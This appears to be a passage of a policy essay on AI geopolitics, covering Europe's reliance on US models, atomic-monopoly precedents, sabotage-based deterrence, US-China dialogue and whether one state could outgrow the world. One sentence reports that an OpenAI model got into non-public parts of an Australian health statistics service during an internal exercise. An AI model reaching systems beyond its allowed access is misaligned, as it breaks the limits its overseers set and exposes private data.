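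A project to end dependence on the United States would at first rely on it for chips and for the AI agents that now write much of a developer's code. Leicht hopes that Washington would not take the project seriously until it was too late to stop it. Europe's record makes that possible, but counting on it would be risky with $500 billion at stake.

The price is also rising. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, and nearly six months have passed since the June order. He estimated the chips needed from what one leading American developer had already scheduled. Anthropic's computing commitments grew by more than half between its leaked draft filing and late October.

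A cheaper project could aim to stay a few months behind the frontier, but Leicht rejects this as an answer to a lockout. If American companies keep their best models private, a follower can't see or distil them, and if they sell access, buying it is cheaper than building a model. That argument leaves out the case where access is usually reliable but fails for a few weeks, as it did in June. A follower's model would then be very useful. Leicht himself suggests in another essay that European allies might keep a company such as France's Mistral as a joint fallback. He doesn't expect any government to fund his proposal, and guywj, who praises it in *The Future's Not Set*, worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

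### The Galileo precedent

Europe has paid for its own version of an American technology before. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make others want systems of their own. Europe paid for Galileo, China developed BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, and between them they spent tens of billions of dollars. Besides protecting itself against denial, Europe wanted work for its space industry.

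Washington never switched GPS off for its European allies. If the possibility alone helped lead them to build Galileo, the June order that cut them off from Fable 5 should give them an even stronger reason to build an alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are also harder to believe for AI, because private companies control the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

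The comparison fails on cost, because Galileo cost roughly €10 billion to build and Leicht's project would cost around fifty times as much. Once the satellites are in orbit, another million people can use the signal at no extra cost, while another million users of an AI model need more chips. European companies were also able to make the satellites.

The comparison with Galileo fails even more badly on speed. European transport ministers approved Galileo in 2002, and it began its first services in December 2016. The delay was embarrassing, but the system was still worth having because satellite positioning was as useful in 2016 as in 2002. Leicht thinks his project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well. By then, frontier capability will have grown 16-fold if it doubles every six months, or 256-fold if it doubles every three.

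Galileo was useful alongside GPS because phones can combine both signals and keep navigating if one disappears. An open-weight model running on a government's own chips provides a similar backup for far less than $500 billion, but it has to be replaced every year or so.

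## Threats and bargains between rivals, from the atomic monopoly to AI

An ally that loses access to a frontier model can complain to Washington and wait, but a rival has less reason to wait because the United States may use the model against it. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in August 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and no other country had atomic weapons.

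### The American atomic monopoly

The atomic monopoly lasted just over 49 months, from the first American test in New Mexico to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, barred officials from sharing nearly all nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. President Roosevelt had promised Churchill in writing that full cooperation would continue after the war, but few people in Congress knew this, and the American copy of the promise was in a file of naval papers. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if he had known of the promise.

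Britain could bargain with its shared control of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave up its share of the ore for two years, along with a wartime right to veto American use of the bomb. In return it got some technical information, none of it about weapons. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Control of a scarce input had gained Britain much less than a working weapon did, a discouraging precedent for trading Dutch lithography machines for AI models.

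Cutting off Britain did little to slow Moscow, which already had spies inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before anyone had tested it. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The US government also helped when, within days of Hiroshima, it published an official account of the project that revealed which methods had worked.

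Soviet engineers had the design but still needed uranium and a way to turn it into plutonium. They started their first production reactor in June 1948, 14 months before their first bomb test. Chips are a similar bottleneck for Chinese AI developers.

The atomic monopoly also gave the United States less influence than one might expect. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and the monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948.

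### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. Its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would surrender its bombs last, once the system was working.

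Moscow proposed the opposite order five days later. Every state would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. Inspection would come later, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet government had serious reasons to refuse Baruch's version. Most UN members voted with Washington at the time, so an authority without a veto would have been largely under American influence. Inspectors would have travelled through a closed country and found its bomb programme. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs, while the Soviet Union would already have revealed its mines and halted its work. The American reasons for refusing the Soviet version were about as good, since without inspection nobody could tell whether Stalin was building a bomb, as he in fact was. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with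 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then stalled in the Security Council.

A fairer offer might well have failed too. Stalin had set up a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and he seems to have wanted his own bomb more than American nuclear disarmament.

### How long Washington thought it had

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied enormously:

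| Estimate | Expected date | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, government science advisers, September 1944 | 1947 or 1948, for any scientifically capable nation | 1 to 2 years too early |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project, 1945 | As late as 1965 | Up to 16 years too late |
| Central Intelligence Group, forerunner of the CIA, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | About 1 to 4 years too late |
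| CIA, 20 September 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years too late |

The last of these came from the CIA three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it. An American weather plane had already collected fallout from the test over the Pacific.

Groves was so wrong partly because he thought Britain and the United States had bought nearly all the good uranium ore. But Soviet troops had found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Moscow soon had mines working in Eastern Europe. Bush and Conant were more accurate because they assumed that any nation with good scientists could repeat what the Americans had done. People who now predict China's AI progress by counting its chips could make the same mistake as Groves.

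### Deterrence by sabotage

A state falling behind in AI may have more options than the Soviet Union, which could do little to stop the Americans building more bombs. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that major powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Each power would then hold back for fear of losing its own project. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes it as probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of conflict in such a race.

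The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival finished its AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A state would start with covert interference and cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres.

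Sabotage could only delay the leader or serve as a threat when the rival demands inspection or a share of the benefits; it would not get the rival a model. A threat of sabotage works only if the rival can see the project, damage it and convince the leader that it would do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival could see the project in time. Their main example of a red line is a huge number of AIs developing the next generation of AI without people, and they expect that stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence. MIRI, a research institute that would rather deter advanced AI development altogether, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a developer can approach the line in small steps. Any model that programs better is also better at AI research, and even its developer can't predict exactly what it will do. A rival could threaten sabotage to get inspectors in, but MIRI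 points out that the rival would need the inspectors to know when to make the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests.

The events of 2026 support the critics here. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster early in the year, and the public did not find out until late November. Chinese intelligence may have known sooner, but a jump that comes from better methods doesn't require new buildings that satellites could photograph.

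In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This example answers the complaint about vagueness but not the one about visibility, because everyone would notice if the grid failed.

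The second premise is easier to defend, at least for now. Frontier data centres are large, expensive and hot, which makes them hard to hide underground, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as remarkably lax. However, MIRI notes that a developer whose training run is sabotaged can resume from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either.

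A delay may be enough if the race is close. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and capability doubles every three months, so its model is twice as capable as the follower's. An attack that delays the leader by six weeks halves the lead, leaving its model only 1.4 times as capable. This helps the follower only if the leader doesn't do the same to it.

The weakest premise is that the threat is credible. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, and that a strike on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers. RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that a state has little reason to give in, because it would lose its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack.

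A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let V be what a state expects to gain from winning the race, K the cost of its programme and p the chance that sabotage stops it. If giving up is worth nothing, the state will still race whenever

(1 − p) × V > K

If success is worth 100 times the cost of the programme, sabotage deters a state only if it works more than 99% of the time. MIRI concludes that rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI as well, which would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the leader races anyway, because it makes the riskiest methods less attractive and forces the leader to spend money on protection.

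The formula also suggests that threats should work best when combined with a decent bargain. If developing AI slowly alongside the rival is worth S to the leader, the leader races only when (1 − p) × V − K is greater than S. A leader that expects to do well from going slowly is therefore much easier to deter.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in a version of the argument in which China tries to slow the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of all three. The result is sensitive to these guesses. Adding ten percentage points to each raises it to 39%, and subtracting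 ten from each lowers it to 15%.

The first of Delaney's guesses may be too high. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, China would have less reason to risk a war over an American lead. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, so a false belief could still lead to an attack.

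A sudden jump would give a rival a stronger motive for sabotage and less time to notice the jump, decide how to respond and make a credible threat, so the rival could act without warning.

### An offer to test Chinese code

The alternative is to offer the rival something. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in April 2026, the month before Trump met Xi in Beijing, proposes that Washington let a negotiated list of important Chinese firms have their code checked with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on tokens. Allied institutions would face fewer restrictions.

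In return, China would show restraint. According to the essay, Washington will tighten chip controls to delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Beijing would see the tighter controls as a breach of the existing truce, so the tests would partly compensate for them. Both countries would also promise not to target civilian infrastructure. Further cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace.

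Under the proposal, when a new model crossed an agreed capability threshold, its developer would also hold it back for a "defensive catch-up period" while defenders fixed the vulnerabilities it could exploit. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever overtook the American ones.

The Chinese firms would get a list of flaws to fix, but would never use Mythos themselves. This is close to the shallowest kind of access there is, so Washington would give up little and Beijing would be rather disappointed. The essay argues that, if nuclear history is a guide, a credible conversation about control won't be possible until China has comparable capabilities, so it proposes only a few stabilising principles in the meantime.

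### Whether either side could trust the deal

Distillation would pose little risk to the United States under these terms, because Anthropic's staff would send the requests and the cap would limit the answers. The bigger problem is China's two-day reporting rule, which could reveal to Beijing unpatched flaws in shared components such as Linux. Anthropic could reduce that risk by telling the maintainers first and waiting for a patch.

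Checking that China was keeping its side of the deal would be much harder. Hackers who have hidden access to a power grid do nothing visible until they use it, and a fall in detected intrusions might only mean they had become better at hiding. Washington also couldn't take back a patch if China resumed its attacks. It could release the tests in small batches, each depending on good behaviour since the last, though someone would still have to judge that behaviour.

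The deal would require Beijing to show an American firm the source code of China's most important companies. Beijing is already wary of Anthropic. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall the company's models, citing flaws that could let the United States monitor users.

Beijing would also want to know whether the engineers had reported everything they found. A Chinese firm could plant flaws in the code and check whether the report included them. Suppose it planted 20, and Mythos would normally find 80% of such flaws. An honest tester would report 16 on average, while one that kept back a tenth of its finds would report 14.4. Chance would usually move the result by one or two, so the firm couldn't tell the two testers apart with only 20 planted flaws. It might be able to with hundreds, but not if the tester kept back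 only the few most useful finds.

A pause before release is easier to check because the date a model goes on sale is public. But outsiders can't see how an intelligence agency uses the model during the pause, so Beijing could see a longer pause as a longer head start for the NSA.

If China is three months behind and an American developer holds back a model for four months to give defenders early access, a Chinese developer could sell an equivalent first. A reciprocal pause would prevent this if both sides kept to it. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer can give defenders early access, but two weeks is much shorter than the months a large jump might require.

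Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a wider problem with verification. China would probably refuse any inspection that covered weights, training data or code, because Chinese experts fear that joint tests could become a way to spy. The inspections Baruch proposed in 1946 met much the same objection. Without such inspection, promises would be hard to verify. Chinese experts also doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it.

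Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think inspection is harder for AI than it was for nuclear technology. Nuclear facilities are visible and have few other uses, while the same AI can serve an army or a bank, so an inspector would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running the two on different hardware. This might help with weapons, but a bank and an army need the same capability from a model when they look for flaws in Linux.

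MacCarthy proposes that auditors run the same tests on American and Chinese models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Sites that distribute open-weight models in the United States would host only those that passed. Part of this needs no agreement from Beijing, since anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. Chinese testers can't do the same with a closed American model. If China now keeps its best models closed as well, Washington will lose its only way to inspect them without Beijing's consent.

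### What the talks have produced

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they went badly. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

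Official talks then stalled until Mythos, which Geopolitechs thinks may have helped to revive them. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* said this could end a two-year freeze. Both governments have a clear interest in keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to do so.

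In September, Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). During Xi's state visit later that week, the two countries agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, with another round of talks due in November (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*).

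The United States and China have not settled on a name for their dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term. Beijing still calls it an AI dialogue.

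By mid-November, neither Washington nor Beijing had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about something like that. If a new model were suddenly much better but had done nothing wrong, its developer would presumably have no incident to report, so the channel might give no warning of a jump.

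Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the earlier agreement on nuclear weapons, but he did not explain how either side would check that the other was complying. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

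Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Nothing they have announced gives either country access to the other's models, and there is no public sign that American officials offered to test Chinese code with Mythos.

### How far the atomic comparison goes

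The atomic case is a good guide to some of what could happen with AI. The Soviet Union, a capable rival, caught up sooner than most US officials expected, and a US law that shut out Britain, an ally, did not prevent this. Negotiators of any serious AI treaty would also face the same argument over whether to disarm or inspect first.

The comparison is weak on ownership. In 1946 the US government owned the bombs, the factories and the secrets, so Baruch could offer to hand them over. Trump can't offer Mythos to a Chinese bank in the same way. Anthropic excludes Chinese companies under its own rules and could keep doing so even if Washington lifted every control. Beijing could more easily keep a promise to pause, because it has more power over its developers.

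American businesses also lost no customers when the United States withheld the bomb. AI is a commercial product in both countries, and American companies rely on Chinese models as well. According to MacCarthy, Airbnb reportedly uses an Alibaba model for customer service, and Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Stalin had no comparable product to withhold from American companies. These ties make a long and complete separation expensive for both countries, though the June order showed that a short one is still possible.

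The biggest difference between the atomic bomb and AI is that copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A state that stole the drawings for the 1945 plutonium bomb still needed about six kilograms of plutonium for each bomb it built. A state that already had the chips to run a frontier model could end an AI monopoly in a day by stealing the weights.

Matching one AI model would not give a rival lasting parity. A first-generation atomic bomb could still destroy a city decades later, so the Soviet test of 1949 changed the balance permanently. The United States responded by building the hydrogen bomb, tested a full two-stage device in November 1952, and kept that lead for three years. AI developers release better models every few months, so a rival that steals or matches one may have to do it again before the end of the year.

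## Whether the leading state could outgrow all others

A four-year monopoly on atomic weapons did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union, and people usually measure AI leads in months. Some writers still think a lead of months could give one state lasting control over the rest. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for such a lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination".

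The argument that the leading state could outgrow all others needs four premises. AI has to speed up AI research, and the leader's advantage has to grow before others catch up. The leader then has to turn better models into goods, factories and weapons, and rivals have to fail to stop the leader by sabotage, embargo or war. Selling access abroad could slow the growth of the lead and put many of the new factories in other countries.

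### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a military version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's army was the world's fourth largest and had dug in, but a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

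Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of progress at the ordinary rate, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He adds that a lead of only months might be decisive.

Whether the leading state could outgrow all others depends on how much AI speeds up research and production. Suppose China is three months behind in AI, roughly its lag on general tests in late 2026. If AI makes military research ten times faster, China's weapons designs would be two and a half years behind at the normal pace of research, a much smaller gap than Iraq's with the US-led coalition. At a hundred times faster, they would be 25 years behind. Nobody has observed either speedup. The coalition had also already built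 its tanks and aircraft, while a state whose AI designs a better missile still needs a factory to make it.

Aschenbrenner thinks that robots will build the factories, that growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would be far ahead within a decade at most. The leader would pull that far ahead only if it kept much of the growth to itself.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on leaks

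In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of mostly 2008 blog posts, economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI project could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

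Hanson's main reason was that innovations spread to others. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all others, but farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners and losers, mainly because people could copy each other more easily. Companies also buy from each other, so a winner's suppliers share its gains. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

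Growth theory gives some support to Hanson. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that ideas are non-rival, so one researcher's discovery can make many others more productive. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Edison got rich from electricity without changing the balance of power, and that every developed country now has it. But that comparison holds only if AI is no more important than electricity, which Yudkowsky denies.

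Yudkowsky replied that AI systems differ too much in design to trade what they have learned. Distillation makes his argument less convincing, at least while the leader sells its models.

Yudkowsky also described when sharing would matter. If progress is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead even when everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steep, a participant can dominate through compound growth when nobody shares, but not when everyone does. If it has cliffs, even full sharing fails to prevent domination, because whoever makes the next discovery may be able to take over before sharing it. He thought AI progress had cliffs. In 2026, Chinese open-weight models stayed within months of the American frontier on general tests despite a sharp acceleration at OpenAI. That looks more like the steep case, the only one in which access policy decides whether anyone dominates, but a larger jump could have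 a different result.

Hanson warned that expecting a winner-take-all race can create one. If each side believes the other will share nothing and use every gain against it, each has reason to do the same. A permanent ban on foreign access to the best models could easily persuade other governments that such a race had started.

### Growth that speeds up with size

A state might reach dominance without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, considers how. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and if they all grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, however, a country can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

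Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and keeps pulling ahead. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can only describe growth before physical limits take over. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much at all.

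Even if growth does accelerate, trade among other countries could stop the leading state from outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries trade freely with each other, they behave like a single economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow all the others combined.

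Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States to more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The American share is already 25% and can't itself grow eightfold, so the factor must apply to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

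The objection that worries him most is that other countries will copy the leader. To prevent that, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling both AI services and physical products, since buyers could take a robot apart to copy it. This would make the country poorer in the short run and conflict with many of its citizens' values. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort of this kind. It thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to try, by extending today's chip controls against authoritarian states.

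An ally has reason to be cautious about joining the leading state's bloc, because the bloc could later split and leave it behind. In Davidson's illustration, 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could stop the bloc from splitting. Canada and Britain might want binding commitments because they lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else.

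### What selling access does to the leader's share

A simpler calculation, with steady growth rates, shows how much access could matter. Let the leader's output grow at rate g₁ and the rest of the world's at g₂. Over t years, the leader's output relative to the rest is multiplied by

e^((g₁ − g₂)t)

A state with 25% of world output produces one third as much as the rest of the world combined. If its output grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, it reaches half of world output after ln 3 / 0.2, or about 5.5 years. If selling access to its models halves the difference in growth, reaching half takes about 11 years.

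| Assumption | Leader's share after 5.5 years |
|---|---|
| The 20-point difference lasts | 50% |
| Selling access halves the difference | 37% |
| The 20-point difference lasts two years and then disappears | 33% |
| The rest of the world speeds up just as much, six months later | 27% |

The result depends heavily on how long the difference in growth rates lasts. If other countries follow six months behind, the leader gets only half a year of extra growth. To reach half of world output in that time, it would have to triple its output while other countries did not grow, which means doubling about every four months. Half of world output is also well short of domination. Reaching 90% would take about 16 years with the full 20-point difference and 33 years with a 10-point difference.

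Selling access to its AI abroad could make the leading state richer even as its share of world output grows more slowly. Suppose its economy grows by 25% a year without foreign sales, while the rest of the world grows by 5%. With sales, it grows by 28% and the rest of the world by 18%. After 5.5 years, its output would be 4.7 times the starting level with sales and 4.0 times without, but its share of world output would be 37% with sales and 50% without. A government would therefore sell if it wanted prosperity, but not if it wanted to dominate.

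These growth rates are invented, and nobody has measured how much access to a frontier model adds to a country's growth. Foreign companies might take years to use such a model well, or they might use it to build a competitor.

### Whether anyone could copy fast enough

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against relying on leaks in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), six years before Davidson's essay. He and Davidson later discussed the question in the comments on the forum version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*.

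Kokotajlo argues that people copy at human speed. If China were making progress at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need months to take apart a new Chinese product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets.

Davidson replied that if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since the copier starts with clues. It turned out that Davidson was picturing a follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was picturing one with only human engineers or AI several months old.

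Davidson then accepted that six months could matter a great deal if progress were very fast. He compared it to the leader having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. But he expects this burst of software progress to run out. Followers would then get equally good AI and might still have years to catch up in factories and machines. Kokotajlo expects the industrial boom to overlap with the software one, so the leader would already have more than half the world economy by the time followers get good AI.

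Access could settle much of this dispute. If German companies can buy the leader's best model, they don't have to rely on an old one for copying. The seller could forbid them to use it for copying, much as American developers already forbid customers to train competing models, but enforcing that ban across the German economy would be much harder. If the seller offered only its second-best model, as Kokotajlo expects, German companies would copy more slowly, though still faster than with human engineers alone.

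### Factories, power and minerals abroad

Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Forethought expects AI to be most valuable when combined with them, so American companies would compete to sell instructions to, for example, German factories. The factories would build robots in Germany, which would then build more there. The German firms might keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete for their business, but a single seller could charge much more.

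In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson adds that Germany could tax this production. Kokotajlo is not reassured because European colonisers also built factories, mines and railways on African and Indian soil.

Leicht made a similar point to 80,000 Hours about bottlenecks. If AI designs a cancer drug, someone still has to test it and build a plant to produce it, and robots and weapons need factories too. He thinks European countries, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work and could use it to make the United States somewhat dependent on them.

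A supplier such as ASML could also refuse poor terms from the leader and wait six months for a follower with equally good AI. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could get round a refusal by hacking ASML, hiring its staff or buying from its suppliers. Davidson doubts it, because much of ASML's know-how is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and ASML needed many years' worth of its suppliers' output to build its factories. He concedes that waiting doesn't help if the leader can sabotage the follower.

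A country could lead in AI models and still fall behind in industrial production. China may have an advantage in electricity. Aschenbrenner expects power to limit the largest data centres more than chips do, and estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. China also refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets in many robot motors. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of them.

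Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubles every 30 years would need about 48 years to recover, one that doubles every year would need 19 months, and one that doubles every week would need 11 days. The leader could therefore recover quickly from cutting everyone off only once its growth is already explosive. Until then it needs foreign suppliers, which gives it a strong reason to keep selling to them.

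A single company would find it even harder to outgrow everyone else. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that had acquired $1 trillion of it and had a nine-month lead would need to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI can do nearly all work. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion at the end of its lead. He later came to think that faster doubling was more plausible, but still thought the company would probably not overtake the rest of the world.

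Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that was far ahead when collecting the rest became practical might claim most of it. Davidson leaves open whether other countries would allow this.

### Nuclear weapons and a shrinking share

An enormous economy would not necessarily let a state dominate its rivals. In an exchange that Davidson posted in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States can't dominate either country, because both can threaten nuclear retaliation.

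Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove the protection of nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Davidson admits that his essay overlooked deterrence, but expects a country so far ahead to find a way round it eventually.

The leader would need extraordinary confidence in its ability to stop a rival's warheads before relying on it. If the rival can launch 200 warheads and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, two would hit on average, and the chance of at least one hit would be 87%. The leader also could not rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy.

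Outgrowing a rival also takes time, unless growth is explosive. A nuclear-armed state that expected to become powerless in ten years could threaten war or try sabotage while it still had the means. It would have less reason to take that risk if it were getting a decent share of the growth. Even a leader that did not need to sell to its rivals might therefore be safer doing so.

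## How forecasts of access and power have fared

The argument that one state could outgrow the rest relies on growth rates nobody has observed, so it may be years before anyone can check it. Forecasts about who would get the best models, and when China would match them, are easier to test because several had dates that have passed or soon will.

### Leicht's order of access

Leicht's essay of 13 May 2026, which predicted scarce access, described the order in which people would get a new frontier model. American security agencies would get it first, and might delay its release or use it against adversaries. Trusted defenders, mostly US firms, would be next, followed by customers who had passed strict identity checks. Everyone else would get the model a few months after its development, mainly inside products such as chatbots.

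| Leicht's forecast | June to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies get the model first | The June executive order offered them up to 30 days with a covered model, if the developer agreed | Right about the rule, hard to check in practice |
| Trusted US firms come next | Over 100 US institutions regained Mythos 5 before anyone else, and about 20 approved companies had GPT-5.6 first | Right |
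| Vetted customers get a stage of their own | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 skipped this stage, though Mythos stayed with approved users | Mostly wrong |
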